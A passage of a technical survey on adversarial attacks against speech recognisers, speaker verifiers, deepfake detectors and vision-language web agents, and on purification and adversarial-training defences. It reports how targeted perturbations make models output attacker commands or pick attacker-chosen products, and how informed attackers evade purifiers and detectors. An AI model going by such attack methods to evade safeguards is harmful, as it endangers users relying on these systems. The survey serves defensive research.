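$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. It exceeds 100% if the system adds enough wrong words. Raising this rate with any gibberish is much easier for an attacker than producing one exact sentence.

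The limit on the perturbation should reflect what people can hear. Researchers often state it as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

where $x$ is the recording and $\delta$ the perturbation. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB its L2 norm is a tenth of the recording's, and at 40 dB a hundredth. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, take 20 dB as a rough threshold for noise that doesn't disturb comprehension, and 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible. Both thresholds are approximate, because human hearing doesn't follow L2 or L-infinity norms closely.

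### Larger speech recognisers

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a good test of the effect of model size because it comes in five sizes trained on the same collection of recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked every size with 200 steps of PGD, with full access to the model. They used 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. The table gives word error rates for the multilingual models. The white noise in the table is as loud as the speech (0 dB).

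| Model | Parameters | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
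| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Larger Whisper models made fewer errors under attack, and the English-only versions showed the same trend. Size helped about as much against PGD as against random noise. At every size, white noise with 100 times the L2 norm of a PGD perturbation did roughly the same damage.

This differs from the result for the DINOv2 image backbones, where a fourteenfold increase in size made no practical difference under a gradient attack. That attack reduced the performance of all three networks to almost zero, so it may have been too strong to reveal any effect of size.

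The last row of the table suggests that more ordinary training data didn't help. The SpeechBrain model was trained on 960 hours of recordings from LibriSpeech, and the multilingual Whisper models on about 681,000 hours. Whisper small was far better than the SpeechBrain model under white noise, but the two had nearly the same error rates under PGD. Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's training gave no extra robustness to untargeted attacks.

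Even the largest model got almost half the words wrong at 35 dB. From the smallest model to the largest, each tenfold increase in size roughly halved the error rate at 40 dB. If that trend continued, reducing the rate to 5% would take more than a trillion parameters. Five models and 75 recordings are a weak basis for that extrapolation, but increasing size alone clearly left error rates high.

Targeted attacks showed less benefit from size. Olivier and Raj tried to make each model output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" on 17 recordings. They succeeded on 82% of recordings for Whisper tiny, 53% for small and 82% for large, so robustness didn't consistently improve with size. The large model did require a perturbation with about three times the L2 norm, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB compared with 36.6 dB for tiny. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only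 above 30 dB, but the averages for the two largest models are below that, so the success rates for those two may be too high.

Some of the apparent gain under PGD could also arise because gradients are harder for the attack to use in deeper networks. In their earlier tests of seven recognisers, Olivier and Raj found that transformers resisted PGD better than LSTMs, an older type of network, but were easier to fool with a targeted attack. That attack succeeded every time on both the base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on speech without transcripts. Again, the larger version required only a slightly louder perturbation, at 32 dB instead of 35.

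Pretraining also made attacks easier to transfer. At 25 dB, perturbations computed on one recogniser built from the wav2vec 2.0 base model raised the word error rate to 80% or more on another built from the same model, and to 46% on the large version. If a company builds a private recogniser on a public pretrained network, attackers may therefore be able to build their own recogniser on that network and use it to compute perturbations that also work on the private one.

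Whisper's multilingual models detect the language before transcribing, which creates a further weakness. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD to make the medium model detect the wrong language. At 45 dB, this pushed the word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data. They also computed a single perturbation from 70 sentences and added it unchanged to new recordings. At almost 40 dB, it raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points.

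These results are for models from 2022. Newer recognisers, and audio-language models that answer questions about recordings, could behave differently.

Adding random noise to Whisper base's input reduced errors under attack more than using a larger model. When Olivier and Raj added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each input, the error rate under PGD at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%. The undefended large model had a higher error rate, despite having 21 times as many parameters. The noise also raised Whisper base's error rate without an attack from 3.4% to 9.6%. Olivier and Raj give few details of how the attack handled the added noise, so a better adaptive attack might undo much of the gain.

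### AudioPure

A purifier can add noise in the same way and then try to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Researchers used generative models on audio before diffusion models became popular. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) put a WaveGAN vocoder, which generates a waveform, in front of a speech recogniser. Even when they attacked both together, the output still differed a lot from the attacker's target phrase.

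*Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts DiffPure to sound in a method called AudioPure. AudioPure adds noise to the waveform, uses DiffWave, a published audio diffusion model, to remove the noise, and converts the result to a spectrogram for the classifier.

By default, AudioPure uses only the first three of DiffWave's 200 noise steps. With DiffWave's usual schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about twelve times the main L-infinity budget of 0.002 in the tests. Wu and colleagues found that copying DiffPure's formulas directly left too much noise in the output. DiffPure approximates the noise schedule with a smooth curve, which is inaccurate for a model with so few steps. Wu's team therefore used DiffWave's exact schedule and added less fresh noise during denoising.

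The AudioPure experiments used spoken digits from zero to nine, the speech task most like image classification because each short recording has one of ten labels. The table shows accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and after a query attack that estimates gradients from the system's outputs. The adversarially trained classifier was trained on L-infinity attacks only.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity 0.002 | L2 0.253 | Query attack |
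|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure, on the waveform | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| Diffusion purifier on the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% | not reported |

AudioPure beat adversarial training by 13 points under the L-infinity attack and 19 under the L2 attack, but did 6 points worse under the query attack. Simple filters and smoothing kept at most 1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

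Changing each of the 16,000 values in a one-second recording by the L-infinity limit of 0.002 gives an L2 norm of $0.002\sqrt{16000} \approx 0.253$, which matches the L2 budget. The L2 attacker can therefore make every change that the L-infinity attacker can, and more. AudioPure's 84% under L2 thus comes from a more demanding test than the purifiers' L2 results on CIFAR-10, where the L2 budget is tighter than the L-infinity budget.

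#### Waveform or spectrogram

Under a weak L-infinity attack of ten PGD steps, the spectrogram purifier had 92% robust accuracy, slightly above AudioPure's 89%. After 100 steps, its accuracy fell to 71%, while AudioPure's fell only to 84%. Under L2, the spectrogram purifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 49%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that converting audio to a spectrogram discards information the purifier could use. Another possible reason is that the waveform purifier adds noise to the same values the attacker changed, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation everywhere. In a spectrogram, by contrast, a small change to the waveform can have a large relative effect on a quiet frequency band. The comparison doesn't isolate either cause, because the two purifiers used different diffusion models, and Wu and colleagues trained the spectrogram model themselves.

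#### How far to trust the 84%

The attacker in these tests knew the defence and computed gradients through it using the adjoint method. The first evaluation of DiffPure used the same method, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell sharply once others attacked it with better gradients. Wu and colleagues found that using more than 70 PGD steps, or averaging over more noise draws, barely lowered accuracy further. But those checks also used adjoint gradients, so they can't rule out a fault in the gradients themselves.

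AudioPure should be less exposed to this problem than DiffPure. It calls its diffusion network, DiffWave, three times instead of a hundred, and DiffWave has only about 7 million parameters. An attacker could therefore compute the gradient directly without running out of memory. Such an attack would probably lower the 84% somewhat.

The best amount of noise also depends on the attack. Against a ten-step PGD attack, one noise step gave 94% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.002 but zero at 0.016. At that larger budget, five noise steps gave the best result, 69%. Ten noise steps destroyed so much of the speech that robust accuracy was only 67% even at the smallest budget.

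Wu and colleagues also certified AudioPure by randomised smoothing with one-step denoising. With a noise level of 0.5, certified accuracy was 40% at an L2 radius of 0.25, which is almost the whole budget of the PGD tests. This guarantee is unusually relevant because image certificates usually cover only a small part of the L-infinity budget. However, the smoothed system got only 45% of digits right without an attack, compared with 97% for ordinary AudioPure. A lower noise level might give a better result at this radius, but Wu and colleagues reported only 0.5 and 1.0.

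### Whole sentences

Transcribing a sentence requires more detail than telling ten digits apart. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put AudioPure's waveform purifier in front of DeepSpeech and tested it on 900 sentences of one to seven seconds. They used a targeted attack designed to make DeepSpeech output phrases such as "open all doors". They computed the attack on DeepSpeech alone, without accounting for the purifier.

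Without purification, the attack succeeded on 71% of the short sentences and 94% of the long ones. Two noise steps cut the success rate to zero for all lengths, which Kühne and colleagues call a complete defence. But an attack counted as successful only if DeepSpeech output the target phrase exactly, and preventing an exact match is much easier than recovering what the speaker said.

A user of this system would be safe from the attacker's command but would still often get a useless transcript. On long sentences, two steps raised character accuracy (100% minus the share of characters in error) only from 24.7% to 40.1% under attack, and lowered it from 86.1% to 64.8% without an attack. Four steps gave the best result on attacked sentences, 44.9%, but lowered accuracy without an attack to 52.2%.

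Much of this damage may come from the recogniser. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran AudioPure with one noise step on 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed them with a large Whisper model. The word error rate was 3.2%, compared with 3.9% without purification. In Kühne and colleagues' tests, one step was enough to lower DeepSpeech's character accuracy on long sentences by 12 points. The recordings differ, but Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise probably explains much of the contrast. A larger recogniser may therefore make purification practical even without being robust itself.

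Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier to detect attacks. If the transcripts before and after purification differ by more than a set amount, the system flags the recording. This caught 94% to 98% of attacked sentences but also flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary ones. The researchers didn't test an attacker who tries to keep the two transcripts similar.

### Speaker verification and the role of noise

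A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It turns each recording into a vector and accepts the speaker if the vectors are similar enough. Researchers measure its performance by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of impostors it accepts equals the percentage of genuine speakers it rejects. Lower is better, and an attack can push the rate far above 50% by making recordings of different people look more similar than recordings of the same person.

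*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) reported the first diffusion purifier for this task. PGD attacks raised the equal error rate from 0.8% to 91.7%, and the purifier lowered it to 3.3%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead lowered it to 3.7%, with about the same loss of accuracy on genuine recordings. The attackers did not know about either defence.

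The diffusion model's main added benefit was better sound quality. A longer-trained version of the purifier scored 3.1 on a standard measure of perceived speech quality, compared with 1.6 for added noise. In a small listening test, people heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases.

By July 2026, Bai and colleagues had tested AudioPure using one noise step, with and without denoising. An attacker unaware of the defense raised the equal error rate to 69.35%. Full AudioPure lowered it to 3.85%. Noise alone lowered it to 4.05% and took less than a tenth of the time. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise.

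That conclusion depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. The table gives equal error rates for the same verifier under a 50-step attack. In the last column, the attacker computed gradients through the whole system, including the defence.

| Defence | No attack | Unaware attacker | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | not applicable |
| Added noise (0.01) | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
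| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

One step of DiffWave's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so AudioPure and the added-noise defence start from almost the same noisy recording. The two perform nearly equally against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Against an attacker who knows the defence, the error rate with noise alone is four times as high as with AudioPure. Denoising therefore contributes to robustness, although the test with an unaware attacker did not show this.

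The last two rows show Bai and colleagues' own method. A network learns noise suited to each recording and mixes it with random noise to counter the perturbation while keeping the speaker's voice recognisable to the verifier. This did about as well as AudioPure without denoising. Adding a denoiser trained on the learned noise improved the sound but raised the error rate against an informed attacker to 20.60%, so denoising isn't always an advantage.

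These figures may still be too favourable, because all the defences are random and Bai and colleagues do not describe averaging the attack's gradients over noise draws. However, one-step AudioPure sends the gradient through the diffusion network only once, so it avoids the long chains that made DiffPure hard to attack. The 10.40% is good evidence that AudioPure keeps some robustness, although an informed attack nearly tripled its error rate.

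The 2023 purifier did much worse in the new tests, with an equal error rate of 28.15% under the same unaware attack that left AudioPure at 3.85%. According to Bai and colleagues, it denoises the recording without first adding noise, although the 2023 paper describes a noising step. If the tested version did skip that step, its poor result supports the view that the initial noise matters.

The new tests also included four verifiers with between 6.4 million and 50.2 million parameters. Without a defence, all four were highly vulnerable, with equal error rates of around 80% in most cases after 200 attack steps. When the one-step learned noise was added and the attacker was unaware of it, the rates were 4.45% and 2.90% for the two smaller verifiers and 0.70% for both larger ones. Dithering produced the same pattern on images, where a larger network helped only once the dithering had disrupted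 the perturbation. The verifiers also differ in architecture, and the largest was trained on a different set of recordings, so size may not be the only reason for the lower error rates.

### Voice cloning

Voice cloning systems read text aloud in a person's voice, given only a short sample of that person's speech. A speaker encoder turns the sample into a vector, and a second network generates speech to match it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) changed the sample so that its vector resembled a different person's. They let each value in the audio change by up to 5% of the sample's loudest point, which they acknowledge is a fairly large limit.

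PGD succeeded every time on the undefended system. A diffusion purifier cut its success rate to 2.34%, but the purified voice's vector was closest to the correct speaker's in only 84% of cases. In the remaining 14% or so, the purified voice resembled someone other than the original speaker or the attacker's target.

Adversarial training recovered the correct speaker more often, in 96% of cases, while the attack succeeded in 4%. It also kept the generated speech much closer to the original voice than purification did. On a scale where 1 means identical vectors, the similarity was 0.33 with adversarial training, 0.15 with purification and 0.37 for an unattacked sample. However, adversarial training raised the equal error rate on ordinary recordings from 1.0% to 4.6%. Training on a weaker attack raised it only to 2.4%, but PGD then succeeded 38% of the time.

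The purifier appears to leave the 1.0% rate unchanged, but only because a separate classifier decides which samples to purify. That classifier recognised every attack of the kinds it had been trained on, and Li and colleagues left unfamiliar attacks for future work. They computed their attacks on the speaker encoder and report none computed through the purifier or designed to fool the classifier. The 2.34% figure therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

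### Deepfake detection

Purification can be counterproductive when the goal is to detect synthetic speech. A deepfake detector relies on faint traces that speech generators leave, and a purifier may remove those traces along with the noise. If an attacker adds a perturbation to a fake recording, purifying the recording to remove the perturbation could therefore help the fake escape detection.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured this problem on three detectors. They cleaned the spectrogram with a diffusion model trained on both real and fake speech, so that it would learn to keep the traces. For one detector, AASIST, strengthening the cleaning from the best uniform noise level, 160 of 1,000 steps, to 280 steps raised the equal error rate from 1.9% to 6.3% without an attack and from 20.8% to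 24.4% under an L-infinity attack. Under every attack on every detector, cleaning beyond a certain point increased the error rate.

Their solution is to clean a recording strongly only when it shows signs of an attack. The system first purifies each recording lightly and checks how much the detector's score changes. Perturbations are fragile, so light cleaning should change the score more for an attacked recording than for an ordinary one. If the change is large, the system purifies the original again at a much higher noise level. Otherwise it passes the original on unchanged.

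The selective method worked well against an attacker unaware of the defence. In the final tests on AASIST, the equal error rate under the L-infinity attack was 61.9% with no defence, 9.2% with uniform purification and 4.3% with the selective method. The selective method also did less harm when there was no attack, with an error rate of 1.8% compared with 4.1% for uniform purification. WavePurifier, a 2024 method, extended diffusion purification to longer recordings for speech recognition. It treats frequency bands separately but also cleans every input, and in Kayhan and Yan's tests it did about as well as ordinary uniform purification.

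An attacker who knew the defence mostly avoided the strong cleaning by choosing a perturbation that fooled the detector but changed its score only slightly after light cleaning. The system then flagged only about a third of attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% before. The equal error rate on AASIST rose to 25.0%, hardly better than the 26.7% of uniform purification. On a second detector, RawGAT-ST, the rates were 13.3% and 14.2%. Kayhan and Yan used only 120 real and 120 fake recordings in this test, so differences this small could be due to chance. They left WavePurifier out of the test because it would have needed too much computation.

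Simply rounding the waveform values did best on AASIST, with an equal error rate of 16.7% under the informed attack. The comparison may even favor the diffusion methods because the attacker used BPDA. BPDA suits rounding, which barely changes a recording, but it probably overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers, as it did for DiffPure on images. Kayhan and Yan also limited the attack to 20 steps and eight noise draws, and expect that a longer attack could do more damage.

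## Whether the gains carry over to vision-language models and other visual inputs

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images, and some work as agents that look at a web page and decide what to click. Adversarial training and purification make these models harder to mislead, but both can leave them unable to read small text. Purifiers again do much worse against attackers who know about them.

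### How a perturbed image changes the answer

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open model with three parts. An image encoder, usually the image half of CLIP, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small projection network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time.

An attacker with full access can compute gradients from the answer back to the pixels. For an image $x$, a question $p$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

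$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss for the correct answer. A targeted attack sets $y$ to a sentence of the attacker's choice and lowers the loss. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tried to make LLaVA write three such sentences, including an instruction to visit a web address, using 25 photographs for each. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, all 75 attempts succeeded, even at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

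Much of the damage happens in the image encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared the vectors that reach the language model for attacked photographs and their clean originals. The vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with a robust encoder.

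An agent's decision can depend on a small part of its input. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built pages for an imaginary web shop, each with five product photos, and asked Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, to pick a named product. Accuracy fell to 21%, about chance, when they blanked that product's photo, but was 93.5% when they blanked one of the other photos.

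An attack can also succeed by altering only the text in an image. In photographs paired with a question about written words, an attack limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, while an attack on an equal area elsewhere succeeded on one image out of 21. The stroke attack ran for longer, but it still succeeded half the time when both ran equally long. An attacker may therefore need to control only one product photo on a page, which any seller can upload.

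### Robust image encoders

*Robust CLIP* (2024) describes a cheap way to protect an existing model. The method, FARE, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ so that an attacked image gets nearly the vector that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean image:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x_i+\delta_i) - \phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The new encoder then replaces the old one, and the language model needs no retraining. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses a similar method that compares the directions of the vectors. Staying close to CLIP limits how much adversarial training the encoder can get, and FARE makes only two passes over its training images.

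Both teams led by Malik instead put AdvXL networks into LLaVA and trained the projection and language model to work with them. Some of these networks had learned from captioned web images and then had further adversarial training on ImageNet's class labels. The table shows the 2026 results at a budget of 8/255, with 500 images per test. CIDEr scores a caption by the words and phrases it shares with human-written captions, and scores can exceed 100. The text questions come from TextVQA and are about photographs that contain writing.

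| Image encoder | Parameters | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 304 million | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 304 million | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 304 million | 106.8 | 15.0 | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B, adversarial training on ImageNet only | about 86 million | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
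| AdvXL ViT-H, captions then ImageNet | 632 million | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| AdvXL ViT-G, captions then ImageNet | 1 billion | 108.4 | 45.3 | 22.6% | 9.4% |
| AdvXL ViT-L, captions only | 304 million | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXL ViT-H, captions only | 632 million | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

A larger encoder protects the whole system only slightly better. Doubling the size from ViT-L to ViT-H added 4 points to the caption score under attack and 1.3 points on text questions. Leaving out the ImageNet phase helped much more. For ViT-H, it added 13 points to the caption score under attack and doubled accuracy on clean text questions. Training to name the main object in a photograph probably teaches the encoder to ignore written text.

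The loss in clean accuracy can also be much smaller than earlier results suggested. In 2025, LLaVA with the AdvXL encoders answered only about 25% of clean text questions correctly, compared with 44% with ordinary CLIP. With the caption-only ViT-H, the loss is less than one point. Robustness remains a problem, because an attack still more than halves both of that model's scores.

Malik and colleagues conclude from the 2026 results that learning from images with captions is the critical factor, not scale alone. The table doesn't fully separate the effect of captions from that of scale, because the only encoder trained without captions is also the smallest and was trained on far fewer images.

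These results also depend on the strength of the attack. The attack used here tries to steer the model away from each of several correct captions or answers, then retries at higher numerical precision on the images where this failed. FARE's caption score was 17.9 under this attack and 48.6 under a simpler one with the same budget.

#### Attempts to improve on the encoder

Using two encoders side by side doesn't combine their strengths. In 2025, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both CLIP and the robust ViT-G. Its caption score fell from 125.9 on clean images to 18.1 under attack at 4/255, because the attacker only had to corrupt the vectors from CLIP. ViT-G alone scored 93.2 under the same attack.

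Adversarial training of the projection and language model helps only if the encoder is already robust. With ordinary CLIP, this training lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left robustness at zero. With the caption-only ViT-L, it raised average accuracy on four sets of attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on clean questions by 2.5 points.

Robust encoders also reduce harmful output. In one 2025 test, the attacker optimised an image to elicit abusive text, with a budget of 128/255, and paired it with 1,200 prompts. LLaVA gave 503 toxic answers with ordinary CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with ViT-G. Another attack, HADES, puts harmful content openly into the picture, partly as written words. Its success rate fell from 62% with CLIP to 48% with ViT-G, though some of that drop may be because the robust encoder is worse at reading text.

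The gains don't extend to ordinary changes in an image. As artificial fog went from light to heavy, caption scores fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with ViT-G and 84% with FARE. Fog also reduced the performance of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering under natural variation, and robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

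### Purifying what an agent sees

Purification doesn't change the encoder, so it could avoid these losses. Even plain random noise seemed to work in the 2026 LLaVA tests, raising an unprotected model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over noise draws. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails against an attacker who fully adapts to it.

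Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on their web-shop pages and on TextVQA photographs. On a shop page, the attacker changes the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. The change is visible, but two annotators still identified the products at least as accurately as in clean photos. A perturbation on a real website has to survive shrinking and compression, so the researchers optimised some perturbations through random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

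The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds strong noise where the model's attention is highest and weaker noise elsewhere, then denoises the image. Its diffusion model takes images of 256 × 256 pixels, so the original method shrinks every input to that size. On a page 960 pixels wide, this reduces a product photo from 176 pixels wide to 47. Lin and colleagues instead split the input into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, purified each tile and blended the results. They also cut the denoising from 200 network calls to four, which reduced the time per page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05.

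#### The cost on clean text

On unattacked TextVQA photographs, resizing lowered accuracy by 35.7 points and tiling lowered it by 4.0. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points.

The low figure for tiling relies on a majority vote over 20 purified copies, which takes about 28 seconds per photograph if the copies run one after another. A single purified copy loses 10.8 points on average. Tiling also did much worse on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it lost about 26.5 points and resizing lost 58.8. Avoiding the resize helps a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee that purified text stays readable.

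#### What the 85% means

When the attacker was unaware of the defence, the tiled purifier kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 shop pages with the web-hardened perturbations. Simple transformations that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount or less kept at most 40.0%.

That comparison favours the purifier, because the attacker optimised the perturbations to survive JPEG compression and noise but not diffusion. Without any defence, the perturbations succeeded on 37 of the 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 38%. The simple transformations therefore barely improved accuracy, as expected.

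Lin and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on each page, using 60 gradient steps through the whole defence and exact gradients through every denoising step. For each page, the table reports the worst result from several perturbations. The unaware attacks include some that were not hardened for the web. The difference between the purifier's 87.5% and the earlier 85.0% is no larger than chance could explain.

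| Defence | Clean cost in points | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one uniform noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

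The 85% figure applies when the attacker doesn't know about the purifier. An attacker who does know can make the agent fail on at least 40% of pages. Against that attacker, the purifier still beats JPEG by 49 points, as large a lead as before, so its benefit doesn't come only from the attacker's ignorance.

The purifiers' accuracies under adaptive attack are still upper bounds. Lin and colleagues tripled the attack's steps and added a restart on 20 pages, which lowered accuracy by a further 15 points for the uniform purifier and 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. They report no such check for the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table. The 57.5% figure is based on 60 pages, and its 95% interval runs from 45% to 70%.

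#### Where to add the noise

Divide-and-Conquer's attention mask made no clear difference to robustness. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs, but using a fixed noise level gave 18.3 points higher robustness at the same clean accuracy. SSNI's estimate hardly rose for smooth perturbations, which look like ordinary image content.

Purifying only the important region doesn't preserve clean accuracy either. When Lin and colleagues purified just the product photos, accuracy fell as much as when they purified the whole page. The agent's choice depends on the same pixels that the attacker changes, so purifying them to counter the attack also risks damaging detail the agent needs.

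### Purifiers designed for vision-language models

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, also try to match the noise to the input. Their method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps and computes the image's vector after each one. When two successive vectors are similar enough, it stops adding noise and denoises the image. An attacked image should need more noise before its vector settles than a clean image, which should need little. Fu, Wu and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on captioning and question answering with several models.

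There is also a proof that adding enough noise to an adversarial image restores the correct label. It builds on randomised smoothing but assumes the model recognises the clean image with noise added at every noise level, including levels that leave almost nothing of the picture. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a suitable noise level exists for a real photograph.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, DiffCAP did not reduce accuracy on clean text but gave limited protection. On text photographs attacked at 8/255, accuracy was 60.6% with DiffCAP, 87.6% with tiled Divide-and-Conquer and 22.8% with no defence. Against the larger perturbations on shop pages, DiffCAP's accuracy was only 30%, and in a 20-page test the adaptive attack lowered it from 25% to 10%. DiffCAP probably stops adding noise too early, since low fixed noise levels did about as badly on these pages.

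DiffPure-VLM, from *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), combines DiffPure with a vision-language model fine-tuned to tolerate Gaussian noise, because DiffPure tends to leave some similar noise behind. The paper reports that this combination reduces toxic answers to images attacked at perturbation budgets from 16/255 to 64/255. This is consistent with the speech results, where Whisper handled purified recordings far better than DeepSpeech. But DiffPure-VLM also resizes its input to 256 × 256 pixels, so it would probably lose small text.

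### Input resolution

High resolution preserves text, but it gives an attacker more values to change. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured this effect with three sets of images, each scaled to four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained four kinds of classifier at each size, with and without defences, and searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled the classifiers.

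Perturbation size here is the mean squared change per value. For the most robust model at each size, the change needed to fool the model on 90% of the images was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Forcing a particular wrong answer took a larger change, but the difference also shrank as resolution rose.

The result depends on how one measures the size of the change to the image. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total change can grow while the change per value shrinks. For the food photographs, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255, but the L2 norm rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Higher resolution therefore makes attacks easier under a fixed L-infinity budget but can make them harder under a fixed L2 budget.

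Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the networks. Either way, shrinking the input is not a good solution for an agent. In the web-shop test, the purifier that resized each page lost so much detail that it kept 79.2% accuracy against unaware attackers, compared with 87.5% for the tiled version.

### Point clouds and medical scans

Researchers have also applied diffusion purification to 3D point clouds and MRI scans. A point cloud describes a shape as a list of coordinates. An attacker can move, add or delete points, so a limit on changes to pixel brightness has no direct equivalent. With MRI scans, the main danger is that purification adds plausible but wrong detail, as repeated denoising sometimes did to ordinary photographs. A purifier that makes a scan look more typical could also remove a small lesion, even if nobody had attacked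 the scan.

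## Whether the gains carry over to language models

Adversarial training works on text, and larger language models need fewer adversarial examples to learn from it. Increasing model size without adversarial training is a much less reliable defence, as it was for images. Purification is harder to apply to text, because text has no equivalent of the faint pixel changes that a diffusion model's noise can mask.

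### What changes when the input is text

A language model processes text as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by swapping it for another. Gradient attacks on text therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps, run the model on each candidate and keep the best.

Text also has no natural norm for measuring the size of an edit. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a string of nonsense at the end may make no difference to a human reader. Researchers usually limit how many tokens the attacker may add and where, and check that the correct answer stays the same.

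An attacker who adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ combinations to choose from. No attack can try more than a tiny fraction of them, so the attack success rate depends heavily on how long the search runs. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that adversarial training seemed to protect a search model much better under a short attack than under a long one. Studies of language models therefore often report the attack success rate as a function of the attacker's effort, measured in search steps or FLOPs.

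### Size without safety training

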